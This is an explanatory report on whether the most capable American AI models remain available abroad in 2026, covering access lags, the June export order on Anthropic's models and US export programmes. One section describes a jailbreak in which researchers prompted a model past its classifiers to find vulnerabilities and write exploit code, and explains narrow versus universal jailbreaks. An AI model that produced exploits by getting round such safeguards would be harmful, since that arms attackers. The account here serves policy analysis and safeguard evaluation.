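# Whether the most capable AI models will remain available outside the United States

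## What it means for a frontier model to be available abroad

A frontier model is one of the few most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of American companies build most of them and sell them worldwide, mainly over the internet, to people who use them to write software, analyse documents, find security flaws and do research. Availability abroad means whether a hospital in Lyon or a bank in Nairobi can use the same model as a hospital in Boston or a bank in Chicago, and how much later. In late 2026, customers abroad can usually use models on general sale within days of American customers, wherever the company accepts customers. Access to the strongest cybersecurity functions depends on who the customer is. Models that a company has built but not yet released are unavailable to customers in any country, including the United States.

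### Who builds the models and who holds them

The word "frontier" has two uses. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) applies it to models at or near the state of the art, so a model stops being frontier as better ones appear. California's Senate Bill 53 of 2025 instead sets a fixed threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations in training. The first definition is more useful for questions of access, because a bank, for example, is hurt when its models are less capable than its competitors' models.

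The companies that train these models, known as laboratories, include Anthropic, which makes Claude; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. Much of their advantage lies in compute, the computing capacity (mainly specialised chips) needed to train and run models. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 such chips at a site in Texas, Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). According to a United Nations scientific panel, the United States has about three-quarters of the computing power behind the leading AI supercomputers and China has roughly 15% (The Next Web, 2026). Woodward and Rogoyski note in *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) that all fifty of the top-ranked models come from those two countries. Kenya is pursuing a geothermal-powered data-centre campus, but with foreign partners, platforms and hardware.

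Training produces a large set of numbers, called the model's weights, and whoever holds the weights can run the model. Most American frontier models are hosted, meaning the weights stay on the computers of the laboratory or a cloud company. Customers send requests to the provider, which can stop answering them. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download, and the copies can't be recalled. Chinese companies such as Moonshot and Alibaba now lead in releasing open-weight models.

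A downloaded model still needs chips to run on, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that data centres in most countries lack them. The bank in Nairobi might therefore have a copy of a published model but no machine in Kenya that can run it. If it rents capacity from a foreign cloud company, it again depends on a supplier that can end the service.

### One request, from Lyon and back

Before a doctor in Lyon can use Claude to check a discharge letter against a patient's list of medicines, someone has to open an account. In 2025 Anthropic required individual subscribers to be physically in a country it served and to log in with a phone number from one. It also checked the card's billing address, so a customer could be stopped at payment.

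A hospital would more likely buy through a cloud company. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for its most capable generally available model, lists Amazon, Google and Microsoft as companies that offer it. Buying through one of them means a second company can refuse the hospital, and it gives the hospital little protection if Anthropic cuts off access. When Anthropic withdrew two models in June 2026, customers of the big cloud platforms lost them at the same time as everyone else because, as Woodward and Rogoyski explain, the legal duty fell on the model's supplier.

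The doctor's request then leaves Lyon, but it may not cross the Atlantic. By default, Anthropic sends commercial traffic to data centres in selected countries in the United States, Europe, Asia and Australia, and stores the data in the United States, according to its help page *Where are your servers located?*. Even when the model runs on a server in Europe, it remains within American reach because an American company controls it. Automatic filters check for dangerous uses, and if they find none, the answer goes back to Lyon.

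Providers may also ask users to prove their identity. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes a check that requires a physical passport or other government document and sometimes a live selfie. It lists opening an account from an unsupported location among the grounds for a ban. OpenAI also sometimes requires identification, and its page *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* allows no exceptions.

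These checks cover a user's phone number, payment card, internet connection and passport. Blocking people in a country is different from blocking its nationals, because a Kenyan working in Chicago would pass most of the checks, and an American working in a country without service would fail several.

### Four ways for access to fall short

The clearest limit on availability is a developer's refusal to serve some customers. Since September 2025 Anthropic has turned away companies that are more than 50% owned by firms from countries it does not serve, including China, wherever the subsidiary operates. One reason it gave in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) was that customers can use distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, to build a competing product.

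Access can also come late. OpenAI first gave Astra to a limited set of organisations and promised it to paying subscribers and developers "in the coming days", Axios reported. Businesses in the United Arab Emirates had several possible routes to the model but no confirmed local release date, the technology site tbreak noted at the time. A delay of days hardly matters to a hospital, but Anthropic's Mythos, which is unusually good at finding security flaws, took longer to become available abroad. About fifty early partners, including American companies and agencies, had a preview in April 2026, and organisations in more than fifteen countries, including India, followed only in June, according to Business Today (2026). Even then, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) put the total at only about 200 organisations.

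Weaker access is harder to spot, because the model has the same name but the customer gets less of its ability. Fable 5.2 passes many questions about cybersecurity and biology to older Claude models. OpenAI limits how much text a customer's software can exchange with Astra. Its developer page *GPT-6 Astra* lists limits from 1 million tokens (fragments of words) a minute in the lowest tier to 40 million in the highest, and customers move up by spending more. Neither rule refers to nationality, and both apply to American start-ups too. They make access worse abroad only if American customers can get around them more easily.

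Which models a customer can use sometimes depends on where its data must be processed. A customer who needs processing to stay in the United States can use Fable 5.2 for a 10% surcharge. For processing within other regions, Anthropic's *Deploy Claude confidently, wherever you are* lists Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Haiku 4.5, but not Fable. If that still holds, a hospital in Lyon that must keep patient records in Europe has to use a less capable model than a hospital in Boston that must keep them in the United States.

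Access can also fall short by being revocable, meaning that someone else can end it, even if service today is unaffected. The US government did this in June 2026 with an order that led Anthropic to disable two models for all customers, as described in the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A bank with revocable access might have the newest model for years and still be unwise to build its fraud detection on it. In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht separates three degrees of this risk for an importing country. Providers may overcharge it, they may limit its supply because they want their scarce chips for training runs or domestic customers, or it may lose service altogether, which Leicht thinks would badly damage the exporters as well. Importers can't protect themselves by stockpiling a hosted model's output, as they can with oil.

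### Access lag and capability lag

Late access can be measured by the access lag, which is the time between the first use of a model by American customers and its first use by comparable customers abroad. Capability lag is the time a follower takes to match a result first reached by a frontier model. It measures what others can build, though people often quote it as if it measured what others can buy. Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Is Surging, but Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026) cites a Microsoft report that put China's best model 5.3 months from the frontier, but that figure doesn't show which models a Chinese firm could use.

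A firm can have immediate access to every released model and still be months behind the best model in existence. Suppose a laboratory releases model A to customers worldwide on 1 March, so a Norwegian engineering firm has an access lag of zero. That same week, the laboratory's own staff start using model B, which solves design problems that A cannot. B goes on sale worldwide on 1 September, so the Norwegian firm gets it six months after the laboratory's staff, as does an American firm next door to the laboratory. If a Norwegian developer matches B's results the following March, its capability lag is twelve months, counted from the day B first produced them. An observer who knew only B's public release date would put the lag at six months.

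Gaps of this kind exist, though their usual length is hard to establish from outside. OpenAI's staff had Astra "weeks before launch", according to the company's *GPT‑6 Astra*. Such internal use puts the company ahead of all its customers.

The two lags also interact. A country that loses access to hosted models falls back on whatever open-weight or domestic model it can run, and that model's capability lag determines how much the country loses.

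### Customers whom the laboratories treat differently

An access lag compares the same type of customer across countries, because the laboratories treat different types differently. Consumers buy subscriptions with usage limits and have almost no say in the terms. Firms sign contracts and can connect the model to their own software, but they may need to take an extra step before using a new release. For example, OpenAI left Astra switched off for enterprise customers at launch until their administrators enabled it.

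Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, as updated in October 2026, loosens the safeguards on its models for security workers in three tiers. Individuals can apply for the lowest tier with a photo identity document, and the company aims to answer in two days. Penetration testers, who break into clients' systems to test them, need a higher tier with stricter checks and a limit of 75 users. The highest tier covers tests on power grids and interbank transfer systems, and Anthropic reviews every application for it together with the US government. The published rules do not exclude foreigners, but a bank in Nairobi that wants the top tier must pass a review in which a foreign government takes part. Anthropic may also narrow or withdraw access if it sees a breach of its policies.

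Governments both use and inspect these models. An American executive order of June 2026 provides for a voluntary preview of some models by the US government before any other trusted partner, meaning an organisation approved for early or special access. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, contrasts this with the European Union, whose AI Office has published legal powers to demand access for evaluations. Nationality does not always decide who gets access first. Britain's AI Security Institute helped to test the safeguards of Fable 5 in the weeks before its launch, while ordinary American businesses were still waiting. The testing gave British officials knowledge of the model, but it did not give British ministries the model to use in their own work.

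### Whether anyone needs the newest model

This matters less where last year's model is good enough, as it is for much work. Anthropic recommends Opus 5.5, a step below Fable 5.2, for most everyday coding and knowledge work. On AA-Briefcase, a test of knowledge work, Opus 5.5 has a slightly higher Elo rating than Fable 5.2, 1800 against 1785. Woodward and Rogoyski also cite an estimate that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given level of performance roughly every eight months, so a determined state can build a model as capable as last year's.

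Leicht accepts that the case for the very best model is uncertain, but argues that where margins are thin, small differences in capability could be decisive. Firms with weaker AI may lose to rivals with stronger systems, much as trading firms now pay heavily for microseconds. Public offices may be overwhelmed by filings and legal challenges that others write with better tools. The trading example is extreme. It applies better to a software company that bids against American rivals than to the hospital in Lyon, which does not lose patients to Boston by using an older model to write its letters.

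The argument is strongest on security. Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) that Anthropic found Mythos needed 31 minutes to write a working attack on an already disclosed flaw in the core of Windows. Defenders used to count on some time between a flaw's disclosure and its use by attackers. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found that the best model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps of a simulated attack as the best model eighteen months earlier. Woodward and Rogoyski point out, however, that most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings such as unpatched systems and default passwords, and that sorting logs or reviewing code does not require a frontier model. They conclude that a trailing capability is "a floor, not parity".

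Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% on a test of scientific work with software tools, while Fable 5.1, only months older, scored 52.6%. On the Remote Labor Index, which uses real freelance projects, the score rose from 17.9% to 41.3%. A research laboratory in Lyon that had to wait for the newer model would go without help on tasks the older one could not do, though test scores are a rough guide to what the laboratory would have discovered.

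These cases differ in whether the value of the work depends on which models others have. A discharge letter has to meet a fixed standard, and once a model can meet it, a better one adds little. A bank's defences, however, have to hold against attackers who may be using a newer model. The same bank can need the newest model for its security team while an older one is enough for its customer desk.

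The answer also depends on the time span. Access "for a long time" could mean access through the next model generation, which is only months at the pace of 2026. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June and was selling Fable 5.2 in November. It could mean access over the next few years, long enough for new laws, data centres and rival laboratories to change who depends on whom. It could also mean access during a period in which AI systems do most AI research. A laboratory that kept its best model for internal use would then be using it to build the next one, and six months might bring as much progress as several years did before. A government in Paris or Nairobi could get every released model on the first day and still be much further behind than it is now.

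## How foreign access to American models changed in 2026

Until the spring of 2026, customers abroad could usually buy the best American models on the same terms as customers in the United States. The laboratories themselves chose to exclude some countries, including China and Russia, and Anthropic also refused Chinese-owned firms based elsewhere. The US government had never used export controls (legal restrictions on supplying goods, software or services to foreigners) to stop the sale of a particular model. When foreign customers had to wait for a model, local law was often the cause, and such delays are most clearly documented in Europe.

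### European delays before the controls

Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research institute, measured these waits in *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, published in mid-2026. They compared access in the United States, the European Union and Britain to 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. When a model came late or not at all, they searched public sources for the most likely reason. They found that 11% of the releases were late or unavailable in the EU, and 7% in Britain. Those shares come to about 41 and 26 releases, so the 68 cases the researchers explain must count the two markets separately.

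The researchers attribute 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation. Data protection law was the biggest obstacle, especially its rules on training models with personal data, and it held up models that work with images, sound or live video more than text-only models. Nine cases had other causes, such as a shortage of compute or missing support for a language. Britain has much the same data protection law as the EU but waited less often. The researchers attribute this to tougher enforcement in the EU and slower guidance there on how the law applies to language models. Meta delayed or withheld the most, about 26% of its releases in the EU and 15% in Britain.

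A count of releases gives a minor image model the same weight as a flagship, so the researchers also checked who had to wait for whichever model ranked highest at the time on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many tests. Britain never had to wait, and the EU waited only once, for 71 days, for the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. European developers could still use that model from the first day through its API, which lets a customer's software send requests to the model.

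Delays also became rarer. In the first five months of 2026, none of the four companies delayed or withheld a publicly released model in the EU or Britain. The researchers suggest that the companies had become better at compliance and more eager to sell widely, while regulators had clarified the rules. Markeviciute (2026), in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, thinks Europe could lose ground again if it applies its copyright rules too rigidly. The researchers found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had delayed any model, but its provisions on general-purpose models became enforceable only in August 2026, after the study's data ended.

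Researchers noticed a newer kind of restriction in 2026. Developers released several models, including Claude Mythos, GPT 5.5 Cyber and GPT Rosalind, only to selected organisations. The researchers now suspect that American national security concerns are a bigger barrier to European access than European law.

### Mythos and the first selective releases

In April 2026, Anthropic departed from its usual practice of general sale and gave Claude Mythos Preview to members of Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and repairing flaws in important software before attackers could get similar tools. Axios reported that the company believed at the time that no existing safeguards were good enough for a public release. Techzine, a technology site, counted more than forty organisations at the start, including Amazon, Apple, Microsoft, Google and the Linux Foundation. They could use the model only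 for defensive security work. Most of the first partners were American, including government agencies and several banks, according to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*, though Britain's AI Security Institute could also test the model.

People abroad benefited from this indirectly, because they also use Apple's and Microsoft's software and receive the fixes. But a bank in Nairobi could not run Mythos on software its own staff had written, and that software would be just as exposed once attackers had a comparable model.

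The European Commission spent the spring trying to get access to Anthropic's Mythos. Lucilla Sioli, head of the Commission's AI Office, said that talks with Anthropic had not produced any access, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. OpenAI had by then given the Commission one of its new models. In May, thirty members of the European Parliament wrote to the Commission to demand access for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Anthropic declined a parliamentary committee's invitation to a public hearing, citing short notice, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. The company then agreed to let ENISA into Glasswing. ENISA would be the first EU body with access, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (1 June 2026). The two sides had not yet settled the conditions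 or the date.

On 9 June Anthropic launched a stronger model under two names. Fable 5, with strong safeguards, went on general sale, and Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offered it to all its customers the same day (AWS, 2026). Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went to a small group that already had Mythos Preview. Most foreign customers could use Fable 5 from the first day, which was a return to the old pattern.

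The two versions differ mainly in their classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests and answers. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company deliberately made Fable's classifiers over-cautious. They block plainly harmful requests, such as one for a chain of software exploits, but also ambiguous ones, such as a search for vulnerabilities, and some that are probably harmless. A jailbreak, an unusual prompt that gets round the classifiers, may therefore give access only to material that is probably harmless. A universal jailbreak would be far more serious because it would open up a whole class of dangerous behaviour. Within days, Anthropic and the US government were arguing about how serious a particular jailbreak was.

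### The order of 12 June

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 by "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", including the company's own foreign employees. An American official confirmed that the order came from the Commerce Department, according to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the American law firm Greenberg Traurig. The firm knew of no earlier case in which the government had used export controls against a particular frontier model. Chow (2026), in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks*, also called the measure the first of its kind.

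The order restricted access by nationality, regardless of where a person was. It required Anthropic to cut off a Kenyan analyst at a bank in Chicago, but in principle allowed an American living in Nairobi to keep access. Anthropic could not reliably tell foreign nationals from Americans when they made a request, and the order took effect immediately, so the company switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

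Many requests reach Anthropic through other companies' software, so checking passports at login would not have solved the problem. A sales platform or coding tool may pass on questions from hundreds of employees, and Anthropic cannot see their nationalities. Greenberg Traurig advised firms to find all their software that could call either model, directly or through a supplier, and to be ready to block or reroute those calls.

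Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, remained available, so most customers switched to the next model down and kept a working service. The exceptions were firms whose software called Fable 5 by name or adopted the newest model automatically, and had no substitute set up. Their tools could fail on Saturday morning even if nobody there had deliberately chosen to depend on a three-day-old model.

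Anthropic announced the shutdown on 12 June, the day of the order. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) dates it a day later, but Anthropic's own account is more reliable. The letter arrived at 11:21 p.m. Paris time, so many Europeans would have noticed the shutdown only on 13 June.

The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. At first, Anthropic understood only that officials believed someone had found a jailbreak for Fable 5, and it complained that it had received only verbal evidence. Anthropic later said the order stemmed from a report by researchers at Amazon, which sells Claude through its cloud. The researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case the model had written code showing how to exploit the flaw.

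Anthropic complied but objected. It described the jailbreak as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws, which defenders do every day. It warned that new releases would essentially stop if the government applied the same standard to every company. Writing that day, it agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe models, provided they do so through a transparent process set out in statute.

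Anthropic's best argument came from tests it ran afterwards, in which Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, could all find the same vulnerabilities. Every model tested, including Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit. If those results are right, the order did not keep these abilities from a foreign attacker who was willing to use Kimi.

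Anthropic had an interest in the results of these tests, which cover only the technique in Amazon's report. An official could reasonably have worried about future jailbreaks, because Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5 and Anthropic itself expects that someone will eventually find universal jailbreaks. But researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the original and improved safeguards, and according to Anthropic, they agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

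The order named Mythos 5, but at least some users kept access to the older Mythos Preview. Constantin (2026) reported on 19 June, in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*, that the American companies Dragos and Cisco still had the preview but ENISA had lost its access. The EU had held Anthropic's offer for less than two weeks.

### Americans first, then everyone

The government retreated in two steps. The first came on Friday 26 June, when it allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies (Albergotti and Smith, 2026, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). No foreign organisation was on the list. Until then, the controls had in practice affected Americans and foreigners alike, because Anthropic had shut off access for everyone. Now an American power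 company could regain access to Mythos 5 while a European one with the same need could not.

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 the same day, also under restrictions. It had shown the government its plans and the model's capabilities beforehand, and at the government's request it first limited access to a small group of trusted partners whose names it had shared with officials. The Stack, citing Bloomberg, reported that about twenty partners had access through Amazon's cloud. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI objected to making such restrictions a long-term default because they keep the best tools from ordinary users, security teams and "global partners". It said it had agreed to them because it expected cooperation to be the quickest way to a general release. The company and the administration were still working out the details of the 2 June executive order on voluntary previews.

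OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the general public on 9 July, after the administration approved it (Quartz, 2026). The next day, Tarre (2026) told British readers in *OpenAI launches GPT-5.6 models with new coding push* that the models were available in ChatGPT, in OpenAI's coding tool Codex and through the API. The thirteen-day wait applied to everyone outside the preview, in the United States and abroad, but foreign users were waiting for approval from a government they had no part in electing.

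At about the same time, on 30 June, the Commerce Department lifted its controls on both Anthropic models in a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, and 9to5Mac's *Claude Fable* recorded it as available by 3:30 p.m. The controls had lasted 18 days, and customers had gone without Fable 5 for about 19.

Anthropic restored access to Mythos 5 only for a set of American organisations. Its update of 1 July announces that access to both models "is now restored", but the post beneath the update includes this limit. The company was still coordinating with the government on access for the rest of the Glasswing partners, domestic and foreign, so ending the legal ban on foreigners did not by itself give any of them the model.

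Fable 5 also returned with a new classifier, trained by Anthropic, that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming than before. When it blocks a request, the customer gets an answer from Opus 4.8, an older model. Developers in the United States and abroad would therefore get the older model more often, even if they had never tried to jailbreak anything.

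Anthropic also promised the government expanded early access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, so that officials could test the models and their safeguards before broad release. It promised to share what it learned about jailbreaks and to set aside compute for government research. It also began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would measure how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. Amazon's discovery would presumably have scored low on the first measure, since weaker models could do the same things. An agreed scale might help prevent another shutdown over a minor finding, but it would be a voluntary industry standard and would not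 bind the Commerce Department.

Chatham House, a British think tank, expected many companies and allies to welcome the reversal, but did not think the government's changeable approach was good for security. Foreign security teams and safety institutes had lost access to the models or could no longer be sure of keeping it. Chatham House thought this weakened the cooperation that countries would need in a shared emergency, without slowing the models' development. Companies could also no longer predict whether a model they were about to adopt would stay available.

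### The autumn releases

Anthropic kept the two-track system for its next models. On 1 September it put Fable 5.1 on general sale and limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in areas such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). In its announcement, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and repeated that it was working with the government to include foreign partners.

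OpenAI followed on 3 September with GPT-6 Astra, the first of its models that it rated "critical" for cybersecurity, meaning the model could potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI had already slowed the release to add safety tests. Axios reported that OpenAI gave Astra to organisations in a programme called Daybreak Access before paying customers got it, and kept the most powerful cybersecurity functions for a small group of trusted testers.

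ENISA had Astra within about a week. On 10 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, confirmed that the agency was testing it and had now received Mythos 5 as well, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). That was five months after Anthropic first announced Mythos and more than three months after it agreed to give ENISA access. The agency still did not get the current version, Mythos 5.1, which American organisations had already had for nine days, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*.

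It is unclear why ENISA waited much longer for one model than for the other. The June order explains only part of the difference, because the Commerce Department lifted the controls ten weeks before the Commission's confirmation. Both companies dealt with the same government, and both models could find and exploit serious flaws. This suggests that the companies' choices, or their separate understandings with officials, explain much of the difference.

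European pressure may also have helped. From 2 August the Commission could enforce the AI Act's rules on the most powerful models, and it had announced that it would seek access if necessary. The Commission has not said whether this influenced Anthropic. The Next Web noted that neither side has disclosed which configuration of Mythos 5 the agency received, and that a version with more safeguards could give different test results.

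Britain was in a better position than the EU in the spring but lost ground in September. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported on 25 September, citing Politico and Bloomberg, that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A senior official told Politico that the administration wanted to secure American systems before the companies shared a model with partners, and explained, "Because they're American companies".

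The same official called this the policy for every new frontier model. That does not fit well with what happened in the spring, when the British institute tested Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its launch, during the same period as the US government. As of September, Anthropic had not given the institute access to Mythos 5.1. The institute had no legal power to demand it, because its testing had always depended on the laboratories' voluntary cooperation. The White House reversed its request in October.

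Models on general sale continued to reach foreign customers without such trouble. On 26 October, OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6.1 Terra, a faster and smaller model, to paying subscribers and developers. OpenAI's *ملاحظات الإصدار* (2026), the Arabic edition of its release notes, gives the same date for customers in the Middle East, with a warning that what they can use depends partly on their region. By November, Anthropic had Fable 5.2 on general sale, and security workers abroad could apply for looser safeguards through its verification programme.

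### Access lags in days

The table gives the access lag for the main releases of 2026. The figure is an estimate or a limit where only the month, or only the date of a public confirmation, is known.

| Model | Users abroad | First American use | First known use abroad | Access lag in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Most foreign members of Glasswing | April | June | About 60 |
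| Claude Fable 5 | All customers | 9 June | 9 June | 0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | ENISA | 9 June | By 10 September | Up to 93 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | General public | 9 July | 9 or 10 July | 0 to 1 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | All customers | 1 September | 1 September | 0 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | UK AI Security Institute | 1 September | None by 25 September | At least 24 |
| GPT-6 Astra | ENISA | 3 September | By 10 September | Up to 7 |
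| GPT-6.1 Terra | Paying customers | 26 October | 26 October | About 0 |

Foreigners got the general versions at practically the same time as Americans. Versions with fewer safeguards took weeks or months to reach them, and ENISA's quick access to Astra is the only case in the table that suggests a shorter wait for a model with dangerous cybersecurity skills. But the evidence on restricted models is thin. After June it comes from two public bodies that mainly wanted to test the models, and a foreign bank or power company that wanted Mythos for its own defences may have had a shorter or longer wait.

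The access lag of zero for Fable 5 also doesn't reflect the most serious interruption of the year. Customers everywhere lost the model for about 19 days, and the lag stayed at zero only because Anthropic cut off Americans too. If the company had been able to check every user's nationality on 12 June, Americans could have kept using Fable 5, and the lag for everyone else would have been about 19 days.

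## The view that frontier capability will keep reaching other countries

The general releases of 2026 reached most countries within about a day of the United States, which supports the view that foreign customers will keep access to the best American models. People who hold this view argue that American companies and the American government both want the world to use American AI, and that a capability withheld from foreigners soon stops being exclusive because competitors elsewhere learn to build something similar.

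Companies have a financial motive to sell their models abroad, because training costs the same however many countries they sell in, and every foreign customer helps to recover that cost. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment (2025) used similar reasoning about chips. They warned that excessive US controls would cut American firms off from major markets, probably slow AI development and endanger the country's lead. They still wanted some limits, with different rules for different groups of countries.

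### The American AI Exports Program

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025). Its stated aims are to have other countries adopt American AI technology and standards, and to make them less dependent on technology from America's adversaries.

Supporters see China as the adversary. *Recommendations for Promoting American AI Abroad* (2025), from the Washington defence think tank CNAS, says that Alibaba and Huawei already market "AI in a box", which combines Huawei chips, Alibaba's cloud and ready-trained models for buyers with little technical expertise. The America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China* adds that American standards for building and using AI will spread with American products. On this view, the United States loses when another country's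 health ministry uses Chinese AI, even if no American company wanted the contract.

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, presented the offer at a summit in India in February 2026. He defined AI sovereignty as "owning and using best-in-class technology" and advised countries against trying to become fully self-sufficient, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). He also announced new financing, including a World Bank fund to help countries adopt AI, and a Peace Corps branch that would send technical volunteers.

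The order's main instrument is the American AI Exports Program, under which groups of companies offer foreign buyers a "full-stack package". Each package must cover five layers:

1. chips, servers, data storage, networking and cloud services;
2. systems for preparing and labelling data;
3. AI models and systems;
4. security for those models and systems;
5. applications for particular uses, such as healthcare or agriculture.

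The government can support the packages it selects with loans, guarantees, equity investments and insurance against political risk.

Every package therefore includes models, but they need not be the newest ones. For models, the detailed conditions in the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) concern ownership, so a consortium could meet them with last year's model. Americans must own and control at least 51% of the company that holds the rights to the model, and no "country of concern", such as China, may own or control it. An open-weight model from a friendly country can qualify if an American company installs, adapts, secures and supports it. In exceptional cases, a foreign company can supply the model for a package sold in its own country.

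Buyers can also take only some of the layers, so a sale might include chips and cloud services but no model. Selection for the programme does not guarantee an export licence or financing. If the US government put a new model under export controls, a hospital in Lyon that had bought one of these packages would have no special right to that model.

The programme has moved quickly since the spring. Companies submitted 78 applications by the summer deadline, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps of the American AI Exports Program* (2026). In November the Commerce Department chose the first 33 consortia, led by 19 companies including Microsoft and IBM, according to the Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* (2026). By then the department had renamed the programme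 the American SI Exports Program, with "SI" short for "Super Intelligence". American diplomats will present the packages to foreign buyers as a list of options. A second phase, open to applications from 30 November, lets companies seek support for single deals without offering all five layers.

Some of the packages offer less than the new name implies. The package from Salesforce, a business software company, runs on its own xGen models and on other developers' models, according to *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026). A buyer might get a frontier model through it, or only a competent sales assistant built on an older model.

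Washington has also made agreements directly with governments. Under the latest, announced on 23 November, it will authorise exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar through 2028, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). A third are for Qatar's national AI company, and the rest are for data centres in Qatar that American companies operate. The announcement does not mention models. The chips could run American models close to Qatari customers, though Washington could still restrict their use.

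A chip rule that took effect four days earlier similarly favours American operators. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the chips are for a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States and certain reports are filed. Washington appears comfortable with Brazilians using American AI but more cautious about Brazilian companies owning the hardware.

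To make this dependence easier for buyers to accept, the Institute for Progress recommends putting equipment inside the buyer's country where necessary and using confidential computing, which protects data while a computer processes it. It also wants to help buyers evaluate the models themselves. These measures would make it harder for outsiders to read a hospital's patient records, but they would not stop a supplier from withdrawing the model.

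Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, worry that the programme will merely approve deals that companies would have made anyway. If so, it would be a poor use of public money, but foreign customers could be mildly reassured that their access depends mostly on ordinary commerce and would survive the programme's failure.

### OpenAI's partnerships with governments

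OpenAI makes its own offers to governments through OpenAI for Countries, a programme it started in May 2025 with a goal of ten projects in the first phase. OpenAI (2025) offered to help build data centres in partner countries, give citizens a version of ChatGPT adapted to their language and culture, and raise a fund for local start-ups. In return, partners would invest in Stargate, the company's programme of very large data centres. OpenAI said it would coordinate all this with the US government.

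The United Arab Emirates was the first partner. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes a one-gigawatt computing cluster in Abu Dhabi, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026. It also describes Emirati investment in Stargate sites in the United States. The arrangement gives OpenAI a financial reason to keep the Emirates satisfied as a customer, and it gives the Emirates a stake in the American data centres that OpenAI relies on. Few countries could afford such an arrangement.

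Later partnerships have asked less of governments and focused on getting people to use the products. In Malta, OpenAI supports a national programme that offers a locally designed AI course and a way to get ChatGPT Plus, a paid subscription. OpenAI also offers ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its API to whole education systems, and its first education partners include Estonia, Greece, Jordan and Kazakhstan.

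These partnerships show that OpenAI wants foreign users. In explaining how it adapts its products to different countries, OpenAI wrote that governments want "access to the most capable systems available" and that only a few countries could develop frontier models themselves. But its launch statement sets no deadline for giving partners a new model and doesn't promise to keep supplying one if the US government objects. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches a program to partner with governments on global AI infrastructure* made a related complaint that the company's proposals for Europe were full of demands and short of commitments from OpenAI itself. Maltese subscribers will probably get new models when other subscribers do, but they will be using a consumer product that OpenAI can change.

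### The argument that embargoes defeat themselves

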